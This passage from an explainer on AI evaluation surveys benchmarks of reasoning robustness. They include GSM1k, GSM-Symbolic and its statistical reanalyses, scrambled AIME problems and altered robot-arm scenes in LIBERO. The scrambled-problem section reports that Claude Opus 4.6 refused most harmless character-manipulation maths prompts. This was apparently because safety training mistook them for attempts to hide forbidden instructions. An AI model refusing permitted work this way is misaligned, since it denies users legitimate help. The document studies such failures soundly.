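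*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. For example, a language model that can count may still miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks, without direct access to the letters. Experiments support an explanation of this kind for the random-walk taxi model's failures. For the shortest-path models, however, the detour results, distinction scores and internal measurements all point to a real gap in what they learned.

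Large language models can also fail to use knowledge they have. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) cites work by Calderon and colleagues, who found that leading models could recite many facts in a passage written like Wikipedia but not when asked a question about them. The paper concludes that such a model does not functionally "know" these facts. This is a reasonable objection to crediting a model with whatever researchers can find inside it. The objection is weaker for the random-walk model, because editing its map changes its next move, and the map guides it through almost all ordinary rides.

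The model's accurate internal map doesn't make it a safer driver, since it still makes an illegal move on a quarter of the hardest rides. The drop in performance is a sound measure of how the whole system copes with that kind of detour. It also shows that some ability needed for the task failed, because a legal route was always available. We can't tell from the drop alone whether the model lacked knowledge of the streets, its position or the direction of the destination.

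Testing a model at several detour rates reveals more than testing it at one, because a model that fails after one wrong turn probably has a different problem from one that fails after dozens. That difference affects how a developer should train the model next. The shortest-path models need practice at recovering from wrong turns, which random walks provide. The random-walk model already has that practice, and Beckmann and colleagues suggest training it on long rides that are still far from their destination.

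## Grade-school maths problems with new names and numbers

Researchers trained the taxi networks only on routes they had generated, so they could easily keep the test trips out of the training data. Large language models train on text from much of the web, which may include a test's questions and answers. A high score may then result from this contamination. In 2024 one team looked for contamination in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, by writing new problems of the same kind. Another team changed the names and numbers in the original problems.

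OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. It has about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic, and 1,319 of them are for testing. By June 2024 the best models scored above 95%.

### A fresh set of problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took the rebuilt ImageNet test as their inspiration. Their fresh test set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models. In one of them, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 from the trade, and the question is what price per share he needs when he sells. (The answer is $44.)

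A lower score on new problems could simply reflect harder problems, so the team estimated the difficulty of each GSM8K problem by counting the calculation steps in its solution. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further quality check, 1,375 problems remained. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the answers in the two sets more similar in size.

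They used three checks to see whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem from a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models trained only on text from before 2021 also had similar scores on both sets, though models that old solve few of these problems.

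The models with the largest drops scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every model size, while the leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models lost little or nothing. On two tests of this size, a model that solves 80% of problems can show a gap of about 3 points by chance alone, so chance could explain a gap of 1 or 2 points but not a gap of 8.

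Contamination probably explains part of the larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K's test problems, and models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of 0.6). But even these models had learned some maths. The accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them.

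The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers removed test questions from the training data, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The team leans towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

### One problem, fifty versions

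In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead made controlled changes to GSM8K's test problems. They turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 variants from each.

In one template, a child has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total number of toys to T. The question is how many balls were in the tube, so the answer is always T − (x + y + z). The program that fills in the numbers also picks a new name for the adult in the problem.

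| | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | Total | Bouncy balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 62 − 48 = 14 |
| Range allowed in variants | 5 to 100 | 5 to 100 | 5 to 100 | 100 to 500 | 85 to 200 |
| One variant | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 238 − 148 = 90 |

Changing the name doesn't affect a problem's meaning. New numbers give it a different correct answer, but the method is the same, so a model that had only memorised "14" would fail. The team reviewed ten variants of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

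They tested 25 models, showing each one eight solved examples before every question. They also made versions with one or two extra clauses that affect the answer, and a version with a clause that doesn't. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
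| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers affected the models' results more than changing only the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching each problem to similar ones from training rather than reasoning formally.

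The added clauses are weak evidence for this because they make the problem harder. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 6 + 25 = $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. The second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18. People would also make more mistakes on the longer versions, but the study has no human scores to show how many more.

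As the problems got longer, scores varied more from one set of 100 questions to another. This follows from the lower accuracy, although the team also took it as a bad sign. If a model has the same chance p of solving each of 100 independent questions, its score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 2.2 points at 95% accuracy and 4.9 points at 60%.

### Why 5,000 answers tell less than they seem to

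The comparison depends on the 100 original problems as well as the 5,000 variants. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the originals, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. That interval includes the model's 82.1% average on the variants, and adding more variants would not narrow it.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) makes this point and tests each model's change in score. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the score on the original problems as exact. They have since acknowledged that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

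Two of those four significant results may come from errors in the published scores. Several base models have exactly the same variant scores as their versions further trained to follow instructions. Among the base models, Gemma-7B appears to fall from 50% to 25.6%, and Llama-3-8B appears to rise from 61% to 74.6%. When another team reran both models, Gemma-7B went from 48% to 47.7%, and Llama-3-8B fell from 55% to 47.4%.

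In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and used a different statistical analysis. They start from the premise that 50 variants of one problem are not independent evidence, because they share the same story and steps. A model that can't work out how to find the number of bouncy balls will probably fail every variant. For 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma-2-27B, the largest model in the rerun, got either every version right or every version wrong.

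If answers to two variants of the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula shows that 5,000 answers give an average only as precise as 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 196 independent answers would. But the shared templates can also help. Variants of the same original are roughly equally difficult, so comparing results within each problem removes the large differences in difficulty between problems.

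Długosz and colleagues do both with a mixed model, a kind of regression that allows for groups of related observations. In the usual shorthand it is

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id).

Written out, it is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + uᵢ,

where p is the probability that the language model answers correctly, and Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. Id identifies the template, and (1|Id) gives each template i its own adjustment uᵢ, drawn from a bell curve around zero. An easy problem has a high uᵢ and a hard one has a low uᵢ, for the original and all its variants alike. The effect of interest is β₁. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the odds ratio, the number by which the odds of a correct answer change when the names and numbers do.

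For Phi-2 the odds ratio was 0.23, meaning that the odds of solving a variant were 0.23 times the odds of solving the original problem. A 50% chance of success would therefore fall to 19%, but a 99% chance would fall only to 96%. Phi-2's average fell by only 20 points, from 60% to 39.7%, because many problems are nearly certain successes or failures.

To judge significance, the team drew 100 templates at random from the full set of 100, allowing repeats and keeping each original problem with its variants. They refitted the formula to that sample and repeated the process 2,000 times. They counted the effect as significant if it had the same sign in nearly every refit.

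By this test, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. Running 20 tests makes false positives more likely, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop was still significant. With a single fit instead of the resampling, two more results would have been significant before the correction, although one of those fits was unreliable.

The other 12 models may also have been affected. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop over all 20 was 5.3 points. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B lost 7.1 points but did not meet the threshold. With only 100 original problems, a test can easily miss a drop of that size. Because the models all answered the same questions, the 19 falls are weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, but a small general drop is still more likely than no drop.

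### The variants had larger numbers

The template for the toy problem cannot generate the original problem, because it requires at least 100 toys in total and at least 85 bouncy balls, and the original has 62 toys and 14 bouncy balls. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range of numbers had not grown significantly, but Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the original and new problems and found a clear shift towards larger ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to change only the surface of the problems, but the larger numbers also made the arithmetic harder.

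In a test of simple addition, Ivanova and colleagues found that small models became less accurate as the numbers got longer. They used this result to estimate how often Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the toy problem right if it always chose the correct steps. The estimate was 82.1% with the template's number ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost over all 100 templates. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points, and both differences come from a single template.

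Długosz and colleagues tested the idea on the whole set. They gave each question a number load, γ, by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

Each extra digit adds about 1. The original toy problem has a load of 5.1 and the variant above has 7.4. The team then added this load to the regression:

Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1|Id).

For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. The toy variant's extra 2.2 units would therefore cut the odds roughly in half, before counting any other effect of the new wording. These are the results for the eight models whose scores had fallen significantly:

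| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Gemma-2B | 19 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
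| Gemma-7B, instruction-trained | 31 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

The team concludes that larger numbers account for half of the eight cases. This is convincing for Phi-3.5-mini, where the effect of the variants shrank a great deal, but less so for Gemma-2B, whose odds ratio barely changed. Gemma-2B's result was close to the threshold before the adjustment, so it needed only a small change to cross it.

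The team also asked the eight models to write a short Python program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 then solved 63% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so it could still set up the calculation when the numbers changed. But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because for six of the eight models, just rewording the solved examples also made the drop too small to be significant, and the models still did the arithmetic themselves in that test.

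Some failures combine an arithmetic mistake with a mistake about what to do with the numbers. On the variant with 238 toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error.

This reanalysis covers only open models from 2024 or earlier with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It leaves out GPT-4o and the o1 models and does not test the problem versions with added or irrelevant clauses. Its measure of number load ignores fractions and the difficulty of particular operations.

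### Clauses that should make no difference

Adding irrelevant clauses to the questions caused the largest drops in performance. Ivanova and colleagues found that these drops were statistically significant for all 25 models.

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better even when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail.

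These clauses are supposed to preserve the meaning, but a reader may wonder why anyone would mention the small kiwis if they didn't matter. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports an attempt to separate irrelevant clauses from ones that could change the answer. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. One approved clause offers a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. In a rejected one, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the score.

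On the full set of new clauses, the drop was close to the one in the original study. On the approved clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the same model fell from 94.9% to 63.1% in 2024, so its smaller loss here must be due to the choice of clauses rather than progress in AI.

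A language model used as the judge may approve the clauses that language models find easy to ignore, and reject some that a careful person would also call irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, approved 36% of the clauses, compared with the first judge's 12%, and the two often disagreed. The drops were no larger when its judgments were used, which is reassuring. But some of the original errors are hard to excuse as sensible readings. One problem gives today's prices, adds that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what a shopper should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off today's prices. Neither study tested how people answer the same questions, which would settle which clauses are ambiguous.

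### Competition problems in scrambled text

School maths is now too easy to reveal much about leading models, so testers have moved to competition problems. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American school competition. They left the numbers and the mathematics alone, which avoids the flaw in the GSM-Symbolic templates. The changes fall into four groups:

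- wording: adding "not not" before a term, or swapping words for their opposites and supplying a key
- mixing: weaving two problems together by line, word or character, with an instruction to solve only one
- reversal: reversing the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters in each word
- layout: writing the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or back and forth through a grid

For every change except "not not", the prompt explains how to recover the original text. The team also wrote programs to confirm that no information was lost. Only the mathematics stays equally difficult, though the team describes the difficulty as unchanged. A person would need pen and paper to unscramble some of these problems before solving them, so the unscrambling can itself lower a model's score.

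Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models did much worse, with Qwen3-30B losing 47% and Nemotron-7B losing 53%. Most models coped with changes in wording but lost accuracy when the text was reversed or laid out differently. Scrambling the characters breaks up the familiar chunks of text that language models take as input. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but only 65% when it ran up and down in columns.

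Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open models. Golikov and colleagues found that it had refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating characters, and they attribute the drop to these refusals rather than to failures of reasoning. They guess that safety training or filters caused the scrambled text to be mistaken for an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, a known way of attacking language models, but they did not test this. Because of the refusals, the test largely did not measure the model's ability to do the mathematics.

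A score that counts refusals as wrong answers is the product of two rates:

perturbed score = share of problems attempted × accuracy on those attempts.

Suppose two models each solve 95% of the clean problems. The first attempts 45% of the scrambled ones and solves 95% of those, while the second attempts 90% and solves 48% of those it attempts. Both score about 43% on the scrambled problems. Improving the first model's score would mean changing when it refuses, while the second would have to get better at unscrambling or at maths. The benchmark's results combine refusals with other failures, so Claude's attempt rate and its accuracy on attempted problems can't be calculated from them. Some of the other failures may be answers that ran out of space, since the team cut every answer off at 32,000 tokens (chunks of text) and had set Claude to its highest reasoning effort.

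The same limit may have hurt the open models. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and solved none, so it probably got stuck in loops on many of them. To rule out unscrambling as the cause, the team also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. A model's long working on earlier problems seems to interfere with its work on later ones, even when every problem is in plain text.

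### When the right answer is that there is none

The scrambled problems all keep their original answers, so a model that recognised an AIME problem could still give the answer from memory. A change that makes the old answer wrong would reveal this. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) studied such a change in data from the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a contest to predict from a model's internal activity whether a model that solved a problem will also solve a rewritten version.

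The contest uses seven kinds of rewrite, including rephrasing, new names, typing errors and distracting text. Six of them keep the answer. In the seventh, an expert adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, and the correct response is to report that no solution exists. The organisers take problems that a model always solves in their original form, and calculate its largest drop:

Δ = max (a₀ − aₖ), over the seven kinds of rewrite k,

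where a₀ is accuracy on the original and aₖ is accuracy on rewrites of kind k. They label the model's success on a problem "robust" if Δ is at most 10 points and "spurious" if it is at least 25. This is a strict rule, because one bad result out of seven is enough for the worse label.

On olympiad problems, the contradictory premise decided the label more often than any other kind of rewrite, in 43% of cases across eight systems. Surface changes decided it in 10% or fewer. These figures come from only seven problems, so they are only weak evidence. They also depend on the problem set. On MATH, an older collection of competition problems, a different kind of rewrite, which the organisers label "domain", lowered one DeepSeek model's accuracy by at least 25 points on 86% of the problems it had solved.

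Ishraq and colleagues ran a larger test with 164 contradictory versions of problems from another American competition, all checked by people. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small model trained for maths, did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. A model would do this if it had memorised the answer, but also if it had solved the problem from the other premises and ignored the new one. Qwen3.5-4B used up its allowance of 16,000 tokens in 79% of attempts without settling on an answer. The contest allows up to 100,000 tokens, and with that limit the model might have noticed the contradiction in some of those attempts.

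## Robot arms in altered scenes

Some language models answered the original maths problem even after a new premise had made it unsolvable. Robot models can make a similar mistake. In one simulated scene, a robot arm was supposed to fetch the butter but picked up the alphabet soup, which had been the target in that scene during training.

Such systems are called vision-language-action models. They take camera images and a written instruction, often with readings from the arm's joints, and output a short sequence of arm movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations of a robot doing the tasks.

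### A test close to its training scenes

The most widely used benchmark for these models is LIBERO, released in 2023, in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Developers usually report results on 40 tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 50 attempts per task. Scores are close to the maximum. A deliberately simple model tested by Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *StarVLA-α* scored 94.1% on the Long suite and between 98.5% and 99.8% on the others.

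Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test reuses the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy could therefore score well on this held-out test by replaying roughly the same movements every time.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 simulated tasks, varied 14 factors, including the colour and size of objects, the lighting, the camera position, and physical properties such as friction. Models' success rates typically fell by 30 to 50% under these changes, and by at least 75% when all the changes were made together.

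A model called PerAct succeeded on 34.5% of unchanged tasks and 6.4% of tasks with every change applied. Training it on demonstrations with all the changes raised its score on the changed tasks by 21.1 points, to about 27.5%. That is still 7 points below its score on unchanged tasks, which suggests that some of the original loss came from the altered scenes being somewhat harder in themselves, although the same number of demonstrations also had to cover much more variety.

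Pumacay and colleagues also rebuilt four of the tasks with 3D-printed objects and a real arm. For at least seven of the factors, success in simulation explained 74 to 94% of the variation in success on the real robot. They tried only two alternatives for each factor on the real arm, but the results are still useful evidence that drops in simulation resemble drops on real robots.

### Seven ways to change a scene

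Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, applied the same approach to LIBERO. They varied seven factors:

- layout: adding up to several unfamiliar objects, or moving and turning the target object
- camera: moving the main camera up to twice as far away, moving it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turning it by 2 to 10 degrees
- arm start: changing the angles of the arm's joints at the beginning
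- instruction: having a language model reword the request
- light: changing its colour, direction, highlights or shadows
- background: changing the texture of the walls, floor or table
- noise: adding blur, fog or glass-like distortion, much like the corruptions used to test image classifiers

They generated 2,000 altered tasks for each factor and tested ten models. These are the success rates of five of them, in percent:

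| Model | Original | Camera | Arm start | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
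| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Four of these models score within 3 points of each other on the original test, but their scores range from 4.3% to 59.7% when the camera is moved. OpenVLA-OFT lost 59.9 points, or 62% of its original score, when the arm started in a different pose, even though the objects and the goal were the same.

The published benchmark contains 10,030 of these tasks. Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of the models had solved and balanced the remaining types. Scores on it therefore depend partly on which tasks the 2025 models failed. OpenVLA-OFT's score for arm starts fell from 37.2% to 31.9% after the selection. Later results use the smaller set, so they are not directly comparable with the table above.

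### What the cameras were contributing

OpenVLA-OFT normally has a second camera on the arm's wrist. Retrained without it, the model lost only 2 points on the original test but 43 points when the main camera was moved. The benchmark doesn't move the wrist camera, so a model that has one can rely on a view that is much the same as in training.

Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's picture with a black frame, and three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. When the wrist camera's picture was black too, success fell almost to zero. Relying on the wrist camera is sensible when the main camera gets knocked, but a good score obtained that way is weak evidence that the model can interpret a scene from a new angle.

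The layout results also combine two abilities, coping with extra objects and reaching a target that has moved. Several models did well at the first but much worse at the second. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually was rather than how to recognise it. Their pictures of failed attempts support this in some cases, but a model might also recognise a moved object and be unable to plan a new reach.

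### Instructions that made no difference

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average loss of the seven factors, about 25 points. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. Some of the new wordings were strained, such as "flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. A model that scored well on such requests might have processed language very well, relied on a few keywords, or made almost no use of the request.

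Fei and colleagues gave models blank instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite hardly changed. It could evidently identify the task from the scene, because each scene had come with the same instruction throughout training. Success fell substantially on the Long suite, where tasks have several stages.

In a second test, the team changed which object the arm was asked to fetch. A scene that had always come with a request for alphabet soup now came with a request for tomato sauce, which was also within reach. Success fell to nearly zero, and in almost every recorded attempt the team examined, the arm fetched the original object.

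These two tests explain the good score on reworded instructions. Like the invented booking agent that ignored the screen, a policy that ignores its instruction passes any test that rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. The problem showed only when the target changed.

Fei and colleagues go further and write that almost all the models ignore instructions completely. Their own results don't support such a broad claim, because a policy that truly ignored the words would not lose 25 points when they changed. The suites also differ greatly. On the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 99.0% of reworded requests in the Object suite but only 53.2% in the Goal suite, where the tasks share one scene and the instruction is needed to tell them apart. Seven of the ten models had their lowest score for rewording on the Goal suite. Training there had given them a reason to use the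 words, and they were correspondingly easier to confuse with new ones. (This makes it puzzling that the blank instructions reportedly caused a significant loss only on the Long suite.)

### Two changes at once

A robot in a new kitchen will face new lighting, a new background and a new camera position at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 attempts per pair. They left out reworded instructions because those scores were misleading.

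Their measure of interaction uses four success rates. Call the rate with neither change s₀₀, the rates with only one change s₁₀ and s₀₁, the rate with both s₁₁, and the sum of all four S. Imagine pooling the successes from equal numbers of attempts under each condition. The measure is the covariance between the two changes among those successes:

Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S],

which simplifies to

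Δ = (s₀₀ × s₁₁ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / S².

Δ is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. It is negative if the two changes together remove more successes than that.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of attempts with a moved camera, 71.5% with image noise and 36.7% with both. If its rate with neither was 97.1%, as on the original test, independent effects would give 57.3 × 71.5 / 97.1 = 42.2%. The actual rate was 5.5 points lower, and Δ is about −0.008. By the same calculation, the rates for all 15 pairs of changes were below the independent prediction, by 3 to 13 points. The gap was largest for a moved camera with a new background, where the predicted rate was 50.6% and the actual rate was 37.7%. Fei and colleagues found the interaction statistically significant for 12 of the 15 pairs.

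Whether this counts as compounding depends on the scale. In percentage points, the moved camera lowered the score by 39.8 and the noise by 25.6, a sum of 65.4, but the two together lowered it by only 60.4. In 8 of the 15 pairs, the combined drop was smaller than the sum of the separate drops. However, Δ was always negative, meaning that the combined score was below the independent prediction. If some tasks were fragile and failed under any change, the failures would overlap and the combined score would be above that prediction. The model must therefore have failed some tasks under both changes together that it could handle under either one alone. Tests that alter one factor at a time will therefore tend to make a robot look more reliable than it will be in a new room.

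### From above 90% to zero

Zhou and colleagues published a second altered version of LIBERO in the same month as the first, and reported that models scoring above 90% on the standard test fell to 0.0% under some changes. They varied the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. Scores fell to zero or close to it when they moved objects or changed the task to require a different target or action. The new tasks used only objects and actions from the training data.

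OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the target had moved by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and the newer π0.5 did so at about 0.4. The arm went to where the object used to be. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the model still closed its gripper on the empty space. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the model picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

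A later comparison shows the same division between kinds of change. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, tested five models on four of the changes. These are the averages over the four suites for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | New appearance | New wording | New positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 78.4 | 82.9 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
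| VLA-Adapter | 73.8 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| π0.5 | 86.0 | 94.5 | 26.8 | 24.8 |
| Continuous Reasoning | 84.6 | 94.9 | 39.3 | 37.1 |

Repeating the old movements still works under the changes in the first two columns but fails under those in the last two, so Wu and colleagues call the first two kinds of change "spuriously forgiving". Their model forms an internal plan before choosing its movements. Nearly all its advantage over π0.5 is in the last two columns, where it still fails about three in five attempts.

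Two benchmarks that test layout changes can give opposite impressions of the same model, depending on how strong the changes are. OpenVLA-OFT averaged only 5.8% with new positions in this comparison, but 77.1% under the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus changes include extra objects as well as moved targets, and they keep the target's relation to its neighbours.

### Higher scores by late 2026

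Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen a great deal in a year. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% overall for a model of the same name, compared with 69.6% for the best of the ten models tested in 2025. These are results for several models on the final benchmark:

| Model | Training scenes | Standard LIBERO | Camera | Arm start | Layout | All seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | standard | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
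| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites together | standard | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| The same, trained further | altered | not reported | 92.8 | 30.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | standard | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| π0.5 | unclear | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| ΔWAM | unclear | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 87.8 |

ΔWAM learns to predict both how the arm should move and how the camera picture will change. Much of a predicted video is background that stays the same whatever the robot does. To find the parts that depend on the robot, the developers use a separate model to predict what would happen under eight slightly different sequences of movements. Training then penalises errors more heavily where those predictions differ. Without this extra penalty, the overall score was 79.0%.

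*ΔWAM* describes the 87.8% as the share of all altered tasks that the model solved. But weighting the model's seven separate scores by the number of tasks for each factor gives about 82.8%, which would put it behind π0.5. The model solves 96.2% of tasks when the arm starts in a new position, but fails about 40% of the time when the camera moves or the layout changes. The 96.2% also shows that nearly all of the arm-start tasks are solvable, which had been in doubt.

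It is also unclear which scenes ΔWAM trained on. The paper mentions only "the official demonstrations", which could mean those from standard LIBERO or the altered ones released with LIBERO-Plus. ΔWAM's weak camera score suggests it trained on the standard ones, since training on altered scenes raised OpenVLA-OFT's camera score to 92.8%.

*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of progress without training on altered scenes. Ma and colleagues trained a version of ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO only, then tested it once on each of the 10,030 altered tasks. It solved 80.0%, about 10 percentage points more than the best 2025 model. This version uses a newer image-and-language model and receives extra information about the scene's geometry, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether either caused the improvement.

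Small differences in how people train or run a model may matter as much as its design. *ΔWAM* lists a camera score of 13.8% for the original π0 result and 61.0% for a rerun.

### Training on the test's own changes

Fei and colleagues made the altered training scenes by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements in changed surroundings and keeping the attempts that still succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000 demonstrations. These did not include the test scenes, but the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees.

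Replaying a recording works when the camera or the lighting changes, but it is unreliable when the arm starts elsewhere or the target moves, so the training data left out those last two changes. Training raised the camera score by 37.2 points but the score for arm starts by only 8.6, to 30.3%. Training on six kinds of change therefore transferred only a little to one that the model had not been trained on.

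A perturbation suite becomes an ordinary held-out test once developers draw their training changes from the same family as the test changes. In the opening section's notation, the altered task t(x) then belongs to the training distribution, even when t is a new sample from the family T. The 92.8% is still useful to someone whose cameras will stay within that range, but it no longer measures how the model responds to kinds of change that its developers did not think of.

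Ma and colleagues make this point about RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms. It has clean and randomised scenes, and the usual training data include both. Ye and colleagues report that a model trained only on clean scenes succeeded in 50.3% of clean tests. With randomised scenes added to its training, it scored 88.2% on clean tests and 88.3% on randomised ones. Performance did not drop on the randomised scenes, but they were no longer unfamiliar. The larger amount of training data may partly explain the large gain on clean scenes.

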